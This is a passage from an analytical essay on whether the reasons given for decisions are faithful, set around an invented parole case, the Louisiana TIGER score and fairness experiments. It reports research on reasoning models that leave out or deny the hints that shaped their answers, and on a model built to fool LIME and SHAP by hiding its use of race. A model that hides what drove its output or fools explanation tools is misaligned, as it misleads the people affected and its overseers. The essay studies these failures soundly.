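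Nisbett and Wilson think that people asked for their reasons work out what would plausibly have caused such a judgment, rather than looking inward and observing what happened. In a third experiment, students read a passage from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. A description of the baby's messy crib did not measurably change the passage's emotional effect, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the effect. Students who had not read the description predicted much the same, so both groups were probably relying on the same common-sense theory.

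On this account, people report their reasons correctly when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. A murder is both, so a board member who says she refused a man because of the murder may well be right. Mistakes are more likely about causes that would seem absurd or shameful to her, such as the prisoner's accent or the time since lunch. The experiments cannot show how common such mistakes are, because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (They admit this, and add that their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.)

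### Defending a choice one did not make

*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment in which 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch immediately in only 13% of 354 trials, and in at most 26% when everything they said later was counted.

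In the other trials, participants explained a choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that fitted only the photograph they had not picked, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch found them no different in detail, emotion or confidence from explanations of real choices. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, made the same kind of switch with jam and tea. People noticed no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

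The trick used by Johansson and colleagues shows that a person can give a fluent and confident reason for a choice she didn't make, so fluency and confidence are poor evidence that a reason is genuine. It does not show that people's reasons for their real choices were false. Johansson and colleagues mention the possibility that people always make up their reasons, but call it a radical reading. A board member who had voted against Doyle because of the phone would surely notice a page saying that she had voted to release him, but she might not notice if a language model's draft gave his release plan as the reason for her vote.

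### What people do know about their choices

Later research is more encouraging. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 people. In the main ones, participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent or films to watch, each described by nine attributes, such as size or nearby traffic. They then reported the weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the real weights from the choices. The correlation between reported and estimated weights (1 is a perfect match, 0 is no relationship) averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, gives 0.40 to 0.70 as the usual range in earlier research.

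About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. The averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without these participants. Other people who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy described the weights less accurately, so the participants apparently knew something that they could not have learned just by observing their own choices.

These findings conflict with Nisbett and Wilson's less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues asked only about the nine attributes they had listed, so their method could not reveal an influence missing from the list. Nisbett and Wilson looked for that kind of influence. A board member can probably say whether she gave more weight to the crime or to the courses a prisoner took, but she may not know that his accent also affected her decision. Her explanation to the prisoner would then be fairly honest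 about the proper factors but omit the improper ones.

### Judges who must write reasons

Judges, unlike shoppers, write reasons that an appeal court may review. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) describes the usual expectation that writing reasons, and having to answer for them, will make judges think more carefully and follow the law more closely. Even if it does, the reasons they write may not be the ones that drove the decision.

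Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave American federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war crimes appeal. Each judge's case had one of two defendants, who differed in irrelevant ways, and a weak precedent that either supported or went against the ruling under appeal. The direction of the precedent had no detectable effect, but the rates at which judges upheld the ruling differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

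Spamann and Klöhn had only 32 judges, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (2022), Klerman and Spamann gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no evidence that sympathy affected the result. Researchers cannot simply enlarge their samples by recruiting students. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports an experiment in which 31 judges responded to sympathy but not to the law, while 91 law students did the opposite. This difference between judges and students is also a good reason for caution about applying studies of shoppers to parole boards.

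Some judges may knowingly leave out a reason for their decision. Chinese judges are not allowed to cite earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2021) found that they still spent more time reading precedents than statutes and seemed to be influenced by the precedents, but rarely mentioned them. Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, found that judges who had been improperly influenced could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result. An appeal court might not detect this, because it usually asks whether the stated reasons support the decision, and a trained lawyer can often find reasons that do. Judges who expect an appeal may therefore give reasons that are easier to defend but no more candid.

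Writing reasons can still improve a decision if judges do it before deciding. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, gave Chinese judges information meant to turn them against a defendant. Judges who had to write their reasons before deciding showed significantly less bias than judges who decided straight away. A compulsory period of deliberation worked about as well, so the benefit may come from the extra time. Having someone else write the reasons, as law clerks often do, reinforced the bias. A parole board that votes first and then asks a language model to draft its reasons uses much the same arrangement.

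### What parole boards write

The public sees few of the reasons parole boards give. In an October 2025 survey, Wang found that 15 of the 35 states publish individual parole decisions online. Only Massachusetts, Montana, Rhode Island and Utah include anything about the reasons for a refusal, and Utah includes very little. Other boards may give reasons in letters to prisoners, which the survey did not cover.

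Montana's parole board often publishes stock phrases as its reasons, such as "Parole at this time would diminish seriousness of the offense". In one case the board suggested programmes for the prisoner to take, but some of its reasons were unlikely to change before he could apply again in two years. Another stock reason, an objection from criminal justice agencies, is not among the factors in Montana's statute. It may be one of the board's more honest reasons, since the board could have cited the crime if it only wanted to protect itself.

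A stock phrase can give the real reason for a refusal, as it would if a board refused every murderer at his first hearing because of the murder. But the same phrase fits every murderer equally well, so it cannot explain why the board refused one man and released another whose crime was just as bad.

Courts sometimes reject such reasons. In *In re Lawrence* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that a grave crime committed long ago is not evidence that a prisoner is dangerous now unless something else in the record connects the two. In *Matter of Rossakis* (2016), a New York appeals court ruled against a board that had concentrated on the crime and the victim's family without genuinely considering the prisoner's remorse, achievements and plans. Yet New York courts also accept that a board need not discuss every factor or give them all equal weight. These rulings can make a board explain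 more, but they cannot ensure that the explanation matches its actual reasons. The man in *Copeland* won his appeal because the board had not explained its decision, but he was refused again after a new hearing.

Comparing a board's reasons with its other decisions would be a better test. Suppose a board tells Doyle that he has not taken enough courses, but the transcripts show that it released several men with similar records and fewer courses. Then the stated reason is probably not the whole explanation. Researchers would need many transcripts to do this well, and they could use the 35,105 that Bell and colleagues obtained in California for this too.

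### An exact explanation of 8 points

Explaining Doyle's invented score requires no introspection. His notice can list his points for each of the five items, and under a statute that keeps everyone with 8 points in prison, nothing else affected the outcome. Anyone can confirm this by changing an item and adding up the points again, but there is no way to rerun a parole hearing to see whether the board would have decided differently if the prisoner had had a different accent.

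The notice still does not justify keeping Doyle in prison. A statistician can show him that people arrested young reoffended more often in past cases, but no data can settle where the cut-off should be. His notice would be the same whether the legislature chose the cut-off after a long debate about acceptable risk or because the prisons had room for that many people.

### Dividing a prediction among its causes

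Few complex models can be explained by listing points, so developers often use feature attribution, which divides a model's output among the facts that went into it. A popular method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory. It adds the facts about a person one at a time, records how much each one changes the model's prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order. If a model simply adds up points, each item's attribution is the person's points for that item minus the average person's. The averages here are invented.

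| Item | Doyle's points | Average points | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age at first arrest | 3 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| Earlier convictions | 2 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Age at the hearing | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Earlier breach | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Disciplinary findings | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Total | 8 | 6.0 | +2.0 |

Doyle's convictions added 2 points to his score, but their attribution is slightly negative because the average prisoner has a worse record. Both figures are correct, since the points show how he reached 8 and the attributions show why he is 2 points above average. If a letter gave only the largest attributions, he might think his convictions made no difference, although without them he would have 6 points and be medium risk.

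Attribution methods usually estimate each fact's influence on a complex model's output by feeding the model many altered records. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this. Using data on defendants scored by COMPAS, they built a model that classified real people by race alone but switched to a harmless rule when it detected the artificial records that an attribution method produces. As a result, the explanations from LIME, a popular attribution method, hid the role of race. A parole agency therefore cannot rely on attributions alone to show that a vendor's model is fair, though the experiment is no evidence that any real risk score is built to deceive in this way.

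### When every counterfactual lies in the past

A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem of dividing up the score, because it requires only one change that would have been enough to alter the result. Doyle needs 7 points or fewer to be medium risk. If he were 45 and all else were the same, his age would count for 0 instead of 1, and his total would be 3 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 7.

This is the smallest change in points, but it does little for a man of 41, who can get down to 6 sooner by avoiding another disciplinary finding. The smallest change in time, a slightly later first arrest, is impossible. Designers therefore have to specify in the software which facts a person can change, or it may recommend something useless. Even good advice works only if the rule stays the same. If legislators lowered the cut-off to 6 while Doyle was keeping out of trouble, he would follow all the advice and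 still be classed as high risk.

Paul Reeve, another invented prisoner, is 46. He was first arrested at 16 (3 points), has three earlier convictions (3 points) and once breached his probation (2 points). He has no recent disciplinary findings and gets no points for his age. He also has 8 points, but unlike Doyle he can never have fewer, because all 8 come from facts about his past. He would have 7 if he had one fewer conviction, and 6 if he had first been arrested after turning 18 or had never breached probation.

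Reeve can use the explanation to check his record and to plan for a long stay in prison, but not to guide his conduct. If the cut-off is binding, the law has in effect refused him parole for the rest of his sentence, and the state should tell him so instead of inviting him to apply again. A board that keeps refusing a man because of his original crime leaves him in much the same position, except that its members can change their minds.

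### Language models that explain their answers

A language model has no list of points that would explain its answer, but many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. Researchers can test whether it is one by adding something to the question that changes the answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

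In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases in which it switched to the hinted answer, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. A similar model advising a parole board might follow an earlier panel's recommendation in the file but cite only the prisoner's housing plans as its reason.

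*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), by Iván Arcuschin and colleagues, tested models on ordinary questions without hints. For example, the researchers asked a model whether X was larger than Y and, separately, whether Y was larger than X. If the model answered yes to both and gave reasons each time, at least one set of reasons was a rationalisation. By this measure, GPT-4o mini was unfaithful on 13% of the question pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on was unfaithful on 0.04%.

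Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very well on one test and badly on the other. The test with hints is more relevant to a prisoner who wants to know what counted against him, because a model can be perfectly consistent and still leave out what influenced it. William Walden's follow-up, *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), found that models may deny having used a hint even when asked about it directly. The shoppers similarly denied that the position of the stockings had influenced their choice.

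Chen and Arcuschin tested models from early 2025 or before, so their percentages may not apply to current ones. An agency can run the same kind of test on the model it plans to use. It could add an irrelevant remark to hundreds of old files, see how many recommendations change, and count how often the stated reasons mention the remark. This test would be hard to run on board members because they would soon notice it.

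### One standard or two

If people's reasons are often unreliable, it may seem unfair to reject software because its explanations are unreliable too. John Zerilli and colleagues made this argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). It goes roughly like this:

1. Human decisions are opaque, because people have little access to the processes that produce their judgments.
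2. We nevertheless accept explanations from people in terms of their beliefs and aims, and don't ask what their neurons were doing.
3. Demanding an account of a machine's inner workings therefore sets a stricter standard for machines.
4. Explanations of automated decisions should be of the same kind that we accept from people.

The argument works well against a demand to see every parameter of a model, because seeing them would help hardly anyone. It is a weaker defence of unfaithful explanations. People sometimes misreport their reasons, but that does not excuse giving a prisoner a false account of a machine's decision, particularly when the state could use a score like Doyle's and give him an exact account.

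The best reply is that a person's reasons matter even when they did not cause the decision, because they commit her in later cases. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who observes that a reason is typically broader than the decision it supports. If a board refuses Doyle because of a recent disciplinary finding, it implies that such findings count against other prisoners too, and that this one will matter less when it is no longer recent. Doyle can remind the board of this at his next hearing. An explanation generated for an opaque model creates no such commitment, since the model will process his next file in the same way regardless of the explanation he was given last time. If the explanation also misrepresents how the model reached its decision, it is of very little use to him.

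An agency could narrow this difference by adopting the model's stated reasons as its own and overruling the model whenever its output departed from them. The reply also depends on boards keeping to the reasons they give. A board that repeatedly refuses a man because of his original crime is consistent, but that consistency doesn't help him. Even a board that gives specific reasons can ignore them at the next hearing if nobody compares its decisions. By Wang's count, the public could begin to make that comparison from published reasons in only four states.

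## How people respond to refusals by humans and by machines

A prisoner who reads the reasons for a refusal will judge how fairly the board treated him, whether or not those reasons are the real ones. Psychologists who study procedural justice, notably Tom Tyler and Allan Lind, find that people judge a process by whether they got what they wanted, and also by whether they could put their side (voice), whether the decision-maker was neutral, and whether officials treated them with respect and seemed to mean well.

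Tasioulas and Susienka think a prisoner may have a claim to a human decision even if software would decide just as well. This research suggests that one might also argue for keeping people in the process because prisoners will resent an automated refusal, and people who think the law unfair are less inclined to obey it. That argument depends on how people react, which experiments can measure.

### Reduced to a percentage

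In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) asked people in Britain about invented cases in which a computer had, for example, refused someone a loan, a promotion or the cheapest car insurance. Most cases came with an explanation in one of four styles. For Martin Doyle's parole, explanations in these styles would look roughly like this.

| Style | What Doyle's notice would contain |
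|---|---|
| Input influence | How much each fact raised or lowered his score |
| Sensitivity | How far each fact would have to differ to change the result |
| Case-based | A similar prisoner from the past, and what he did after release |
| Demographic | How often people of his age, sex or income get the same result |

In the first study, 19 people thought aloud as they read the cases. One said the computer was "simply reducing a human being to a percentage" and ignoring the man's actual ability. Others complained that nobody could negotiate with it, or that it judged people by what strangers had done. But some accepted a refusal based on the person's own conduct, such as a failure to repay earlier debts, especially if the person could do something about it. They objected more to refusals based on facts nobody chooses, such as sex or place of birth. By that standard, Doyle's points for a recent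 disciplinary finding are easier to defend than his point for being 41.

These remarks show which objections come readily to mind, but the study included no human decisions for comparison, so it can't show that software provokes them more than people do. An official who charged a young man more because young men have more accidents would invite the same complaint.

Binns and colleagues then ran two online studies. In the larger one, 325 people saw either a single style of explanation throughout or no explanation, and the style made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. In the other, 65 people saw all four styles applied to the same person, as if four lenders or insurers had turned him down. They rated case-based explanations as the least fair, particularly compared with the sensitivity style. A prisoner normally gets one notice, so the larger study is closer to his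 situation. However, its reported tests seem to compare the four styles with one another and not with the group that got no explanation, so it doesn't show that explanations are useless.

Procedural justice was also hard to measure in these studies. A 2001 analysis of 45 studies found a correlation of 0.48 between how fair people thought a process was and how fair they thought its outcome. Binns and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69, so their participants separated the two less clearly. Binns and colleagues also dropped questions about respectful treatment because people found them hard to apply to a computer in an imaginary case. The omission matters because respect is central to the moral case for a human decision.

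### The same refusal from a judge and from an algorithm

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) compared human and algorithmic decisions. Each participant read one version of a short story in which a man called John Smith was refused a refund for a $2,500 camera, denied bail on a drugs charge, or given the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The versions varied in whether a person or an algorithm decided, whether Smith had a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to follow or too complex to describe simply. When an algorithm held the hearing, Smith spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

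Among 1,710 Americans, having an algorithm decide lowered the average rating by 0.47 points, while a hearing raised it by 0.30 and an intelligible decision by 0.31. In a second experiment, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, the algorithm lowered the rating by 0.58, while a hearing raised it by 0.29 and an intelligible decision by 0.30. The averages below come from the second experiment's regressions, and the gaps were calculated before rounding.

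| | Human | Algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 | 0.52 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 | 0.65 |
| Decision hard to follow | 4.60 | 4.06 | 0.54 |
| Decision easy to follow | 4.94 | 4.32 | 0.62 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a state could offset the algorithm's disadvantage by giving people a hearing and a decision they can understand. Together these add about 0.58 points, the same as the gap between the human judge and the algorithm, and an algorithm that offered both did not score significantly below a human judge who offered neither. But the offset works only if the human process lacks them. When both processes included a hearing, the human judge still led by about 0.65 points, slightly more than when neither did, though the increase could easily be due to chance.

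So the result matters most where the human process is poor. In Texas, where the board decides from papers, people might think software with a hearing and an itemised score just as fair. In New York, where the board interviews prisoners, people would probably still prefer the board. Texas could also give prisoners a hearing before a person, which these figures suggest they would think fairer than either the software or the current review of papers.

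Chen and colleagues mention earlier research that may explain why talking to a computer helped at all. People followed social rules with computers even though they knew the rules did not apply. For instance, they rated a computer more kindly when that computer asked for the rating. The true effect of a hearing may be larger than 0.29, because about a fifth of the participants could not correctly recall whether Smith had had one.

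None of these effects is large. In the second experiment, the type of decision-maker and the hearing together accounted for only about 3% of the variation in ratings. In the first, the story made much more difference than the type of decision-maker. When a person decided, participants rated the procedure 1.4 points lower for the camera refund than for the manslaughter sentence, about three times the effect of replacing the person with an algorithm. Perhaps they thought that Smith deserved his refund and that a robber whose victim died did not deserve leniency. If so, their ratings of the procedure partly reflected their opinion of the outcome.

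### Why people rate the algorithm lower

Chen and colleagues also asked participants how accurate and thorough the decision-maker was, whether it understood Smith's perspective, and whether Smith would feel he had had his say. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy could explain 29.3% of the 0.58-point gap, thoroughness 27.3%, understanding 12.0%, and having a say 2.0%. They infer that the gap could shrink, or even reverse, as algorithms become demonstrably better.

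The estimate requires a strong assumption, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They assigned the decision-maker at random, but they could not assign people's beliefs about it. Participants also rated fairness before answering questions about accuracy and thoroughness. Someone who disliked the idea of a machine judge might have given it a low rating and then decided that it was probably inaccurate, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers found plausible reasons for choosing a pair of stockings. In that case, improving the software would not make that person consider it fairer.

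A hearing raised the ratings of both the judge and the algorithm, even though the figure for voice is tiny. The stories already specified whether Smith had a hearing, so replacing the judge with an algorithm could not change much about his chance to speak.

### Reasons about the person

Written reasons may do more than a hearing to close the fairness gap between human and automated decisions. Henning and Langenbach (2024) tested this in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* with 4,250 people in Germany, using decisions about moving an asylum seeker to another reception centre, a daycare place, and admission to a master's programme. Some participants got no reasons, some read that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, and some saw the general criteria. Two further groups also learned how the criteria applied to the case. One was told which facts led to the decision,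 and the other was told what change would have led to a different one.

Decisions seemed fairer when they came with reasons about the individual case than when they came with no reasons or only general criteria. These reasons increased the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human ones, and in some cases effectively closed the gap between the two. Chen and colleagues had found no such difference, perhaps because they varied whether Smith could in principle work out how the decision was made, and did not give participants the reasons.

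If the result carries over to parole, an automated notice that lists Doyle's points could seem nearly as fair as an equally specific letter from a board. It might even seem fairer than a letter that only says release would diminish the seriousness of his crime. But Henning and Langenbach wrote all the explanations themselves, without using a real AI system, so participants had no way to judge whether an explanation was faithful. A specific but false explanation would presumably have raised the ratings too. Metikoš and van Domselaar have this danger in mind when they warn about "procedural sedatives".

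### A brief human review

Most proposals for automated decisions keep a person in the process. Two recent studies suggest this reassures the public. In an online experiment with 264 people, Demir, Rose and colleagues (*AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, 2026) found that participants rated decisions by AI judges as less fair than those by human judges, both in procedure and in how they treated the person. Participants rated decisions made by a person and an AI together much like purely human ones.

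Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) reported two larger experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 people in total, in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*. In some versions, a person reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. The review was sometimes thorough and sometimes brief, according to NJB's notice for a seminar on the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*. Adding a reviewer eliminated the fairness gap even when the review was minimal.

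An officer who spends two minutes on each file cannot find out whose phone it was, but this result means the officer could still make automated refusals seem as fair as a board's. That is tempting for a parole agency. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for the risk that nominal oversight makes a bad system look legitimate. The judges in the SCHUFA case did not stop at the human signature and examined how strongly the lender relied on the score. But the participants in these experiments mostly did not distinguish a careful reviewer from a careless one, so public approval is poor evidence that a review works.

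Adding a reviewer closed the gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals. This may be because people who distrust the courts are less reassured when an official checks the software, though the result alone is not enough to confirm that. Prisoners have their own reasons to distrust officials, so a brief review may reassure them less than the average for the general public suggests.

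### When people choose the machine

Henning and Langenbach list studies in which people preferred automated decisions to human ones in traffic control, university admissions and law enforcement. Support for automation therefore depends on the setting, and evidently not only on how much is at stake.

People who expect a person to be hard on them may also choose the machine. In an economics experiment, players decided how many of their points, worth real money, to put into a shared project. Anyone who held points back faced a penalty and could choose whether a computer or another participant imposed it. Players who had held back a lot tended to prefer the computer when they did not know how severe the penalty would be. Presumably they expected that a person, unlike a computer, would be angry with them. A prisoner convicted of a notorious crime might prefer a computer to a parole board for the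 same reason.

The players generally rated the human and computer punishers as equally fair. The main exception arose when the person could choose between a mild and a severe penalty, while the computer picked one at random. Players then gave the person credit for leniency, rating a mild penalty as fairer when the person chose it, but their ratings of severe penalties did not clearly differ. Refusal is the harsh result in a parole case, so this finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes that prisoners will accept a refusal more readily from a board than from a machine.

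People may be less forgiving of biased software than of biased people. In another experiment, participants rated a model's risk predictions as less fair and less interpretable than an analyst's identical ones. The difference tended to be larger when the mistakes were biased. A state that replaced a biased parole board with an equally biased risk score might therefore face more protest, even though it treated prisoners no worse. The protest could be useful if it led the state to correct the score.

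### Wanting a person and having a claim to one

Suppose an automated system refuses Doyle parole, and he says a person should have decided his case. He may mean that he would have preferred a person, that he thinks a person would have released him, or that the state wronged him by not providing one. Researchers can easily confuse these meanings in surveys and experiments.

Researchers would have to hold the chance of release constant to learn whether prisoners prefer a human decision for reasons other than the result they expect. They could offer prisoners a choice between a board and software, and tell them that each releases 40 of every 100 people with records like theirs. Those who still chose the board would have some reason other than a better chance of release. Mandeep Dhami reports that offenders prefer a human judge even if a human might make more errors, but this does not quite show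 that they have such a reason. A mistaken release is a good result for a prisoner, so he might reasonably choose a judge who makes more mistakes if enough of them are in his favour.

The John Smith stories don't settle the question either. Smith lost in every version, but participants could still suspect that a human judge might have been persuaded, or that the algorithm had missed something. The stories described both decision-makers as highly competent, but participants were apparently less willing to believe this about the algorithm.

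Surveys cannot establish whether Doyle has a claim to a human decision. Even if nine prisoners in ten were happy with software, the tenth might be right that the state owed him someone to answer for the refusal. If all ten wanted a person, that would be a good practical reason to provide one, but the state might still owe them only an accurate decision and a way to correct errors. Huq suspects that the wish for a human official may fade. That would weaken an argument based on public attitudes but would not affect Tasioulas's argument.

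Surveys can test whether the public holds the views that philosophers attribute to it. In the 2026 experiments by Chen and colleagues, people who read about a brief human review were hardly troubled by its brevity. It should have troubled them if most people agreed with Susienka that someone must bear the moral weight of a refusal, and applied this view to what they read. Perhaps people want a human in the process but don't expect much of that person, or perhaps they assumed that even a brief review involved real thought. Neither possibility refutes Susienka, but both make it risky to present her view as common sense.

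### From volunteers to prisoners

The volunteers who read about John Smith had nothing at stake, whereas a prisoner refused parole may have waited years for the hearing, and he has to live with the result and then face the same board again. He also knows more about his case than a volunteer does. If he was disciplined for a phone that belonged to his cellmate, a well-written explanation that relies on that finding may only make him angrier.

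Research on people who have faced real decisions suggests that being ignored is a large part of the problem. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, describe Sarah Myers West's survey of 519 social media users about content removal by platforms, which use both people and software to do it. Of these users, 230 had appealed, and many had trouble doing so. Some could not find out how to start an appeal, and others never got a reply. Having a human moderator does not help if the moderator never answers. Losing an account matters much less than losing two years of freedom, but a prisoner can be ignored in the same way if a board refuses him on paper and nobody replies to his objections.

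In *Osborn*, Lord Reed cited research in which prisoners reacted to a human board with anger and a loss of motivation. That research is no evidence that prisoners would react better to a board than to software, but it does show that prisoners can feel unfairly treated even when people make the decision. A badly handled refusal can also make another refusal more likely if the prisoner loses motivation and so drops his courses or breaks prison rules.

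Whether a refusal helps a prisoner change his conduct depends partly on the information it contains, whoever delivers it. An itemised notice gives Doyle something to work on but gives Paul Reeve nothing. A friendly official might make the refusal easier for Reeve to bear, but she could not turn the notice into useful advice. So a study comparing refused prisoners' trust in a board with their trust in a score would have to ensure that both gave them equally useful information.

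The studies by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia and by Henning and Langenbach varied who decided, whether there was a hearing, and what reasons or information came with the decision, but not who delivered it. They therefore provide little evidence on whether the state should send an official to explain an automated refusal. An agency could test this by keeping the decision and the reasons the same and varying only how prisoners receive them: by letter, from a language model that answers questions, from an officer who had no part in the decision and can't change it, or from an official with the power to reopen it. A few weeks later, the agency could check whether prisoners could say why they were refused, what they could change and how to appeal, and it could follow their conduct until the next hearing. If prisoners did better with the officer who can't change the decision than with the letter,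 that would support human explanation even without human review. If only the official with the power to reopen the case made a difference, the benefit would come from review.

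## Parole systems that give a risk score legal force

Since the summer of 2024, some prisoners in Louisiana have learned by letter that their risk score makes them ineligible for parole. They get no hearing, and the parole board cannot make an exception for them. Seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica in 2025 that no other state automatically excludes large parts of its prison population in this way. In Pennsylvania, for example, the board uses forecasts only as advice. Michigan and the federal government have also given scores legal force, but both leave the decision to a board, which must explain certain refusals.

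### A tool for planning treatment

Louisiana's tool is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University developed it with a $1.75 million federal grant, under a 2014 programme to help states reduce their prison populations. Keith Nordyke, one of its creators, said the plan was to give the most counselling, therapy and job training to the prisoners rated most likely to reoffend.

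In 2018 officials also began consulting TIGER in parole cases. It replaced a 13-question tool that, according to LSU, was 62% accurate, while TIGER is at least 80% accurate. About 42% of released prisoners returned to prison within five years, so predicting that nobody would return would have been right 58% of the time, nearly as often as the old tool. TIGER appears to be an improvement, but 80% accuracy still means up to 200 mistakes in every 1,000 ratings. The figure does not show how many of these are false positives, which would wrongly deny prisoners a hearing.

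ProPublica lists TIGER's main inputs as the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. Nothing he does in prison to rehabilitate himself counts. This matters far more if the score controls access to parole than if it is used to plan treatment. An arrest at 17 may help to identify someone who needs counselling, even though he can't undo it. But if parole depends on the score, a prisoner whose rating is based on his past will get the same result every year. This would happen to the invented Paul Reeve, whose 8 points all come from old facts.

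Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, objects that counting employment makes poor people less eligible for parole than wealthier ones. She also argues that drug convictions count unfairly against black prisoners, since black and white people use drugs at similar rates but police arrest black people more. These are good reasons to suspect bias, but to measure it, the state would have to publish ratings and reoffending by race, as researchers did with COMPAS.

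### Calvin Alexander and Alonzo Allen

Calvin Alexander was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, and he had a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his hearing in September 2024, prison officials wrote to tell him that he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. A history of parole violations is one reason for such ratings, and Alexander had broken his parole after a 1994 drug conviction by drinking and staying out after curfew.

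Alexander can't read or write, so another prisoner read him reporters' questions and wrote down his answers. He said he had no idea how officials calculated the scores, and that they had told him he could do nothing to change his. He knew which category had excluded him but not which facts had put him in it, so he could not have checked whether they were right. Even an officer with no power over the refusal could have read him the letter and gone through the facts with him.

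Alonzo Allen had the same score and a similar criminal history. In 2012, a court had sentenced him to 40 years for drug offences and carrying a gun, and his parole had been revoked twice. In prison, officers had written him up for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. But his hearing was in 2021, when the score was only advisory. His warden told the board that Allen had worked hard on his addictions and had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member asked whether the instrument might be wrong about him, Allen said it was, and the board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later, he was sober and working full time as a truck driver, and he had not broken the terms of his parole.

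The comparison with Allen shows that Alexander lost a chance to give the board information that the score leaves out. It doesn't show that the board would have released Alexander, or that he would have stayed out of trouble. Allen's success also doesn't show that his rating was wrong, because many people with a moderate rating do not reoffend and he may be one of them. Reporters could also have found someone with the same rating who reoffended after a board released him.

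Even in 2021, much depended on who heard the case. One former member, Tony Marabella, said he would not rule someone out for a moderate rating and cared more about what the person had accomplished. Other members refused everyone with a moderate or high rating, so the score was already close to decisive for prisoners who came before them.

### What changed in August 2024

Louisiana's risk score had some legal force before 2024. Under the older statute, reproduced in Justia's *2020 Louisiana Laws* (2020), a prisoner who had a low rating and met several other conditions needed only two votes from a three-member panel, while everyone else needed all three. Act 11, which took effect on 1 August 2024, required a low rating, the other conditions and a unanimous vote for any ordinary grant of parole.

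| Prisoner | Before August 2024 | Since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low rating, other conditions met | Two votes out of three | Three votes out of three |
| Low rating, other conditions not met | Three votes out of three | No parole |
| Moderate or high rating | Three votes out of three | No parole |

The unanimity rule was new only for low-risk prisoners who met the other conditions, while the score rule took parole away from prisoners like Allen, who had always needed every vote. Act 11 also tightened one of those conditions by requiring three years without a major disciplinary offence instead of one.

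The current statute, Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, makes a low rating a condition for granting parole and doesn't mention refusing a hearing. But according to the Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), a prisoner must meet the risk threshold and other requirements before the board can schedule a hearing. A prisoner who doesn't meet the threshold therefore can't use a hearing to say that an arrest on his record was someone else's, which might lower his rating if he was right, so the hearings this rule avoids may not all be pointless. Lawyers and charities may not have expected this. Parole Project's *Our Perspective on Louisiana's 2024 Crime Special Session* (2024) said that people already eligible for parole would remain eligible.

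The statute requires a low rating on a validated instrument approved by the head of the corrections department, but it doesn't name TIGER or say what reoffending rate counts as low. Officials could therefore open or close parole to a large number of prisoners by moving the cut-off between low and moderate, without a vote in the legislature. Louisiana's legislators left others to decide how much risk is acceptable, although one argument for a binding score is that legislators make that decision openly.

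### Why fewer people got parole

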